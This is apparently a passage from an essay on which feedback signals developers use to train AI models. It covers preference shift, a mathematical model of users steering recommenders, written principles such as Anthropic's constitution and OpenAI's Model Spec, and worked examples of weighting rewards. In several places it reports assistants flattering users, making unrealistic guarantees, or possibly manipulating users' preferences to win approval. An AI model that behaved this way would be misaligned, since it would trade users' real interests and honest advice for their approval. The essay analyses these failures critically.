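People who switched to X's ranked feed followed more conservative accounts, so their follow lists partly reflected the algorithm. After Facebook's 2018 change, political parties reported posting more negative material because it spread further. Similarly, Meta's AI characters used more emoji as training went on because earlier conversations were full of them.

That last case concerns the model's habits, but by analogy with feeds, users' tastes may shift too. Someone who has talked to a flattering assistant for a year might rate flattery more highly than she did at the start. None of these experiments retrained a model on ratings from people an earlier version had influenced.

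Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why such a shift would be hard to correct. People's preferences change as they learn, reflect, take up an art or adapt to what is available. Some of these changes leave people no better informed than before, so a developer can't rely on aiming for what a person would want if she were well informed. An assistant optimised for someone's current preferences might manipulate them, and there is no obvious test for which changes are legitimate.

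Discarding all ratings that an assistant has influenced would be a mistake, though, because people often use an assistant to change. If an assistant has helped a student learn to value blunt criticism, her ratings may be better as a result. Paid raters may also weaken the feedback loop if they judge replies more by a company's instructions than by their own habits. Developers could use a comparison group, as platforms can, to measure how much an assistant changes people's preferences, but they would still have to decide whether the change was welcome.

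### How far ahead a user has to look

Some users shape the data on purpose, for example by lingering on posts they want more of. Shirali works out mathematically when this is worth the effort, extending the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues. In Shirali's version, the reflective self decides whether to engage with each item, the impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm is designed to maximise total engagement.

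There are two kinds of item. The tempting kind holds everyone's attention for longer, but some users find the other kind more rewarding. The rest find the tempting kind more rewarding, so the algorithm already serves them well. The algorithm has information about how each group behaves, and it infers a user's group from what she accepts and refuses.

Suppose an engineer gets a benefit of 5 from a brief reply and 4 from a chatty one, and most other users prefer chatty replies. If she accepts the chatty reply, she gets 4 now and 4 every time after that. If she refuses it, she gets nothing now, but the algorithm learns what she wants and gives her 5 from then on. Refusing is worthwhile only if

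effective horizon > r(brief) / [r(brief) − r(chatty)]

Here r is the benefit of each reply. The user's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of interactions she takes into account, where γ is the value she puts on the next interaction relative to the current one. If the better reply is worth 5 and the chatty one 4, the threshold is 5/(5 − 4), or 5 interactions. If the chatty reply were worth only 1, the threshold would be 1.25. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting option is almost as good as the better one. A user whose horizon is below the threshold accepts chatty replies, and the algorithm continues to supply them.

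The threshold applies to users too few to change the algorithm's default. If enough people share the engineer's taste, their refusals make brief replies the default from the start, so the burden falls on people with unusual tastes.

Shirali then adds a button that costs the user a little effort and tells the algorithm she is not interested. The engineer no longer has to refuse every chatty reply to make her point. With such a button, the threshold becomes

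[r(brief) − (k × r(chatty) − c)] / [r(brief) − r(chatty)]

where c is the cost of pressing the button and k is the average length of engagement with brief replies divided by the length with chatty ones. If chatty replies hold her attention twice as long, k is 0.5. She then accepts just under half of them, so that the algorithm gains less from offering them than from offering brief ones. With a cost of 0.5, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The saving disappears when the cost reaches 2.

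The theory has not been tested on data. It assumes that users know how much each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has a complete model of their strategies. Real platforms can be much less responsive, as Mozilla found with YouTube's "Not interested" button.

Within a conversation, telling an assistant "keep it short" should take a user little effort, but it works only if training has taught the assistant to follow such requests. Influencing the next round of fine-tuning is much harder, because one engineer's rejections of chatty replies are outnumbered by everyone else's ratings. If most raters like such replies, she may have to repeat her request in every new conversation.

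### The case for written principles

Developers can also write down how an assistant should behave and train it to comply. In one method, constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles, and developers then fine-tune it on the revisions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that ratings already work partly in this way. Developers often ask raters which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy more. The answers are then evidence about the standard the assistant should meet. This matters when preferences conflict with that standard. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should generate them. If most raters fail to notice a demeaning stereotype, following the majority trains the model to repeat it.

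The paper accepts learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can weigh cost against comfort. For a general assistant, it proposes the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants and help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It would also recognise that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and respect other people's interests.

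Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, from January 2026, describes the constitution as a crucial part of training. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a user's immediate desires from her final goals and her long-term wellbeing. They tell Claude not to flatter people and to encourage only the kind of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection". They criticise media built for engagement and want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. In the two-selves model, they want Claude to serve the reflective self.

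OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage that criticises any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users can ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and lets style adapt to people's preferences. It may be hard to adapt style without also telling users what they want to hear, because flattery is partly a matter of style.

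The main advantage of a written principle is that it can rule out flattery even when every rater prefers it. Outsiders can also read and criticise the principle, which they can't do with the trade-offs inside a reward model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for having the Model Spec is to help more people understand and shape AI.

But a principle has no effect until the model learns it. OpenAI's guidelines already opposed sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave, using language models as judges, and reports consistency gaps of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about rational optimism by making unrealistic guarantees. Those models are old, but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's current models don't fully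 reflect its Spec either. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

### Is this paternalism?

A company that trains an assistant to serve people's reflective wishes has to guess what those wishes are, and it may never learn that it guessed wrong, because the user may never reflect on them. For example, when someone wants sympathy after a bad day, the assistant might suggest that she call a friend. The guess also reflects the values of the people making it. A critic in Lawfare asked whose ethics Anthropic had chosen, and described its constitution as "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because it puts so much weight on individual autonomy and privacy.

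Defenders of written principles can reply that training on ratings isn't neutral either. It favours the user's mood when she rates a reply over her later judgement, and the majority of raters over everyone else. The two companies also limit what their assistants may do for people's own good. Askell and Carlsmith treat moralising as disrespectful and tell Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction that she will change her mind as her decision.

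These limits largely address the charge when the assistant acts openly, because the user can read the warning and send the email anyway. They help less with what she can't see, such as which considerations the assistant left out. Users can tell the assistant to override some of the Spec's principles, and someone who asks in advance for blunt criticism has made that choice herself. But research on feed controls suggests that few people will do this, so the company's defaults will apply in most cases.

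Writing the principles more fairly would answer more of the objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes aiming for principles that people with different values would endorse after fair deliberation, and approximating that agreement when time or computing power is short. Current practice is far from this. Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, with contributions from people inside and outside the company and from several Claude models.

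### Choosing and weighting the signals

The table compares the signals a developer could use. The costs are rough judgements, and some of the evidence comes from feeds.

| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Typical error | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Very low | Every user | Mistakes being stuck or misled for being satisfied | Facebook's internal tests of its 2018 formula |
| In-the-moment ratings | Low from users, higher from paid raters | About one reply in 1,000 for hearts at Meta | Favours flattery and cheerful endings | Han and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |
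| Surveys | Moderate, because they interrupt people | At most one view in 10,000 at Kuaishou, with predictions for the rest | Depends on the wording and on who answers | Khambatta and colleagues; Bakhshi and colleagues |
| Instructions | Effort for the user | Most requests, but few lasting preferences | Omits things the user knows but doesn't mention | Popowski and colleagues; *Should I State or Should I Show?* |
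| Delayed feedback | High and slow | Only outcomes that someone can check or simulate | Confuses luck with good advice | Liang and colleagues |
| Written principles | High to write, low per reply | Every reply, including unforeseen cases | The model doesn't comply, or the authors chose badly | *SpecEval*, for compliance only |

Developers usually combine several signals, and the weight given to each can decide which reply scores highest. Suppose a job applicant asks an assistant to improve a cover letter. One reply flatters him and suggests many small changes. Another polishes the letter as he asked. A third, frank reply warns him that the letter never mentions the main skill in the advertisement. A reward model predicts three reactions to each reply, on a scale from 0 to 1.

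| Predicted reaction | Flattering | Polished | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps chatting | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gives a thumbs-up | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Says a month later that it helped | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The next table gives the total scores when one reaction has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, with the winner in bold.

| Reaction with the most weight | Flattering | Polished | Frank |
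|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps chatting | **0.68** | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gives a thumbs-up | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.42 |
| Says a month later that it helped | 0.36 | 0.50 | **0.62** |

Each reply wins once, although the predictions never change. Giving delayed feedback the most weight may not work, because such feedback is scarce and the reward model may predict it badly. If it predicts 0.5 for all three replies, the flattering reply wins again, with 0.60 against 0.50 for the polished reply and 0.44 for the frank one. Chatting and thumbs-ups then decide the result, even though delayed feedback still has most of the weight. A written rule against insincere praise would exclude the flattering reply, and the polished one would then win. The applicant would get a better letter, but he still wouldn't learn that it leaves out the main skill.
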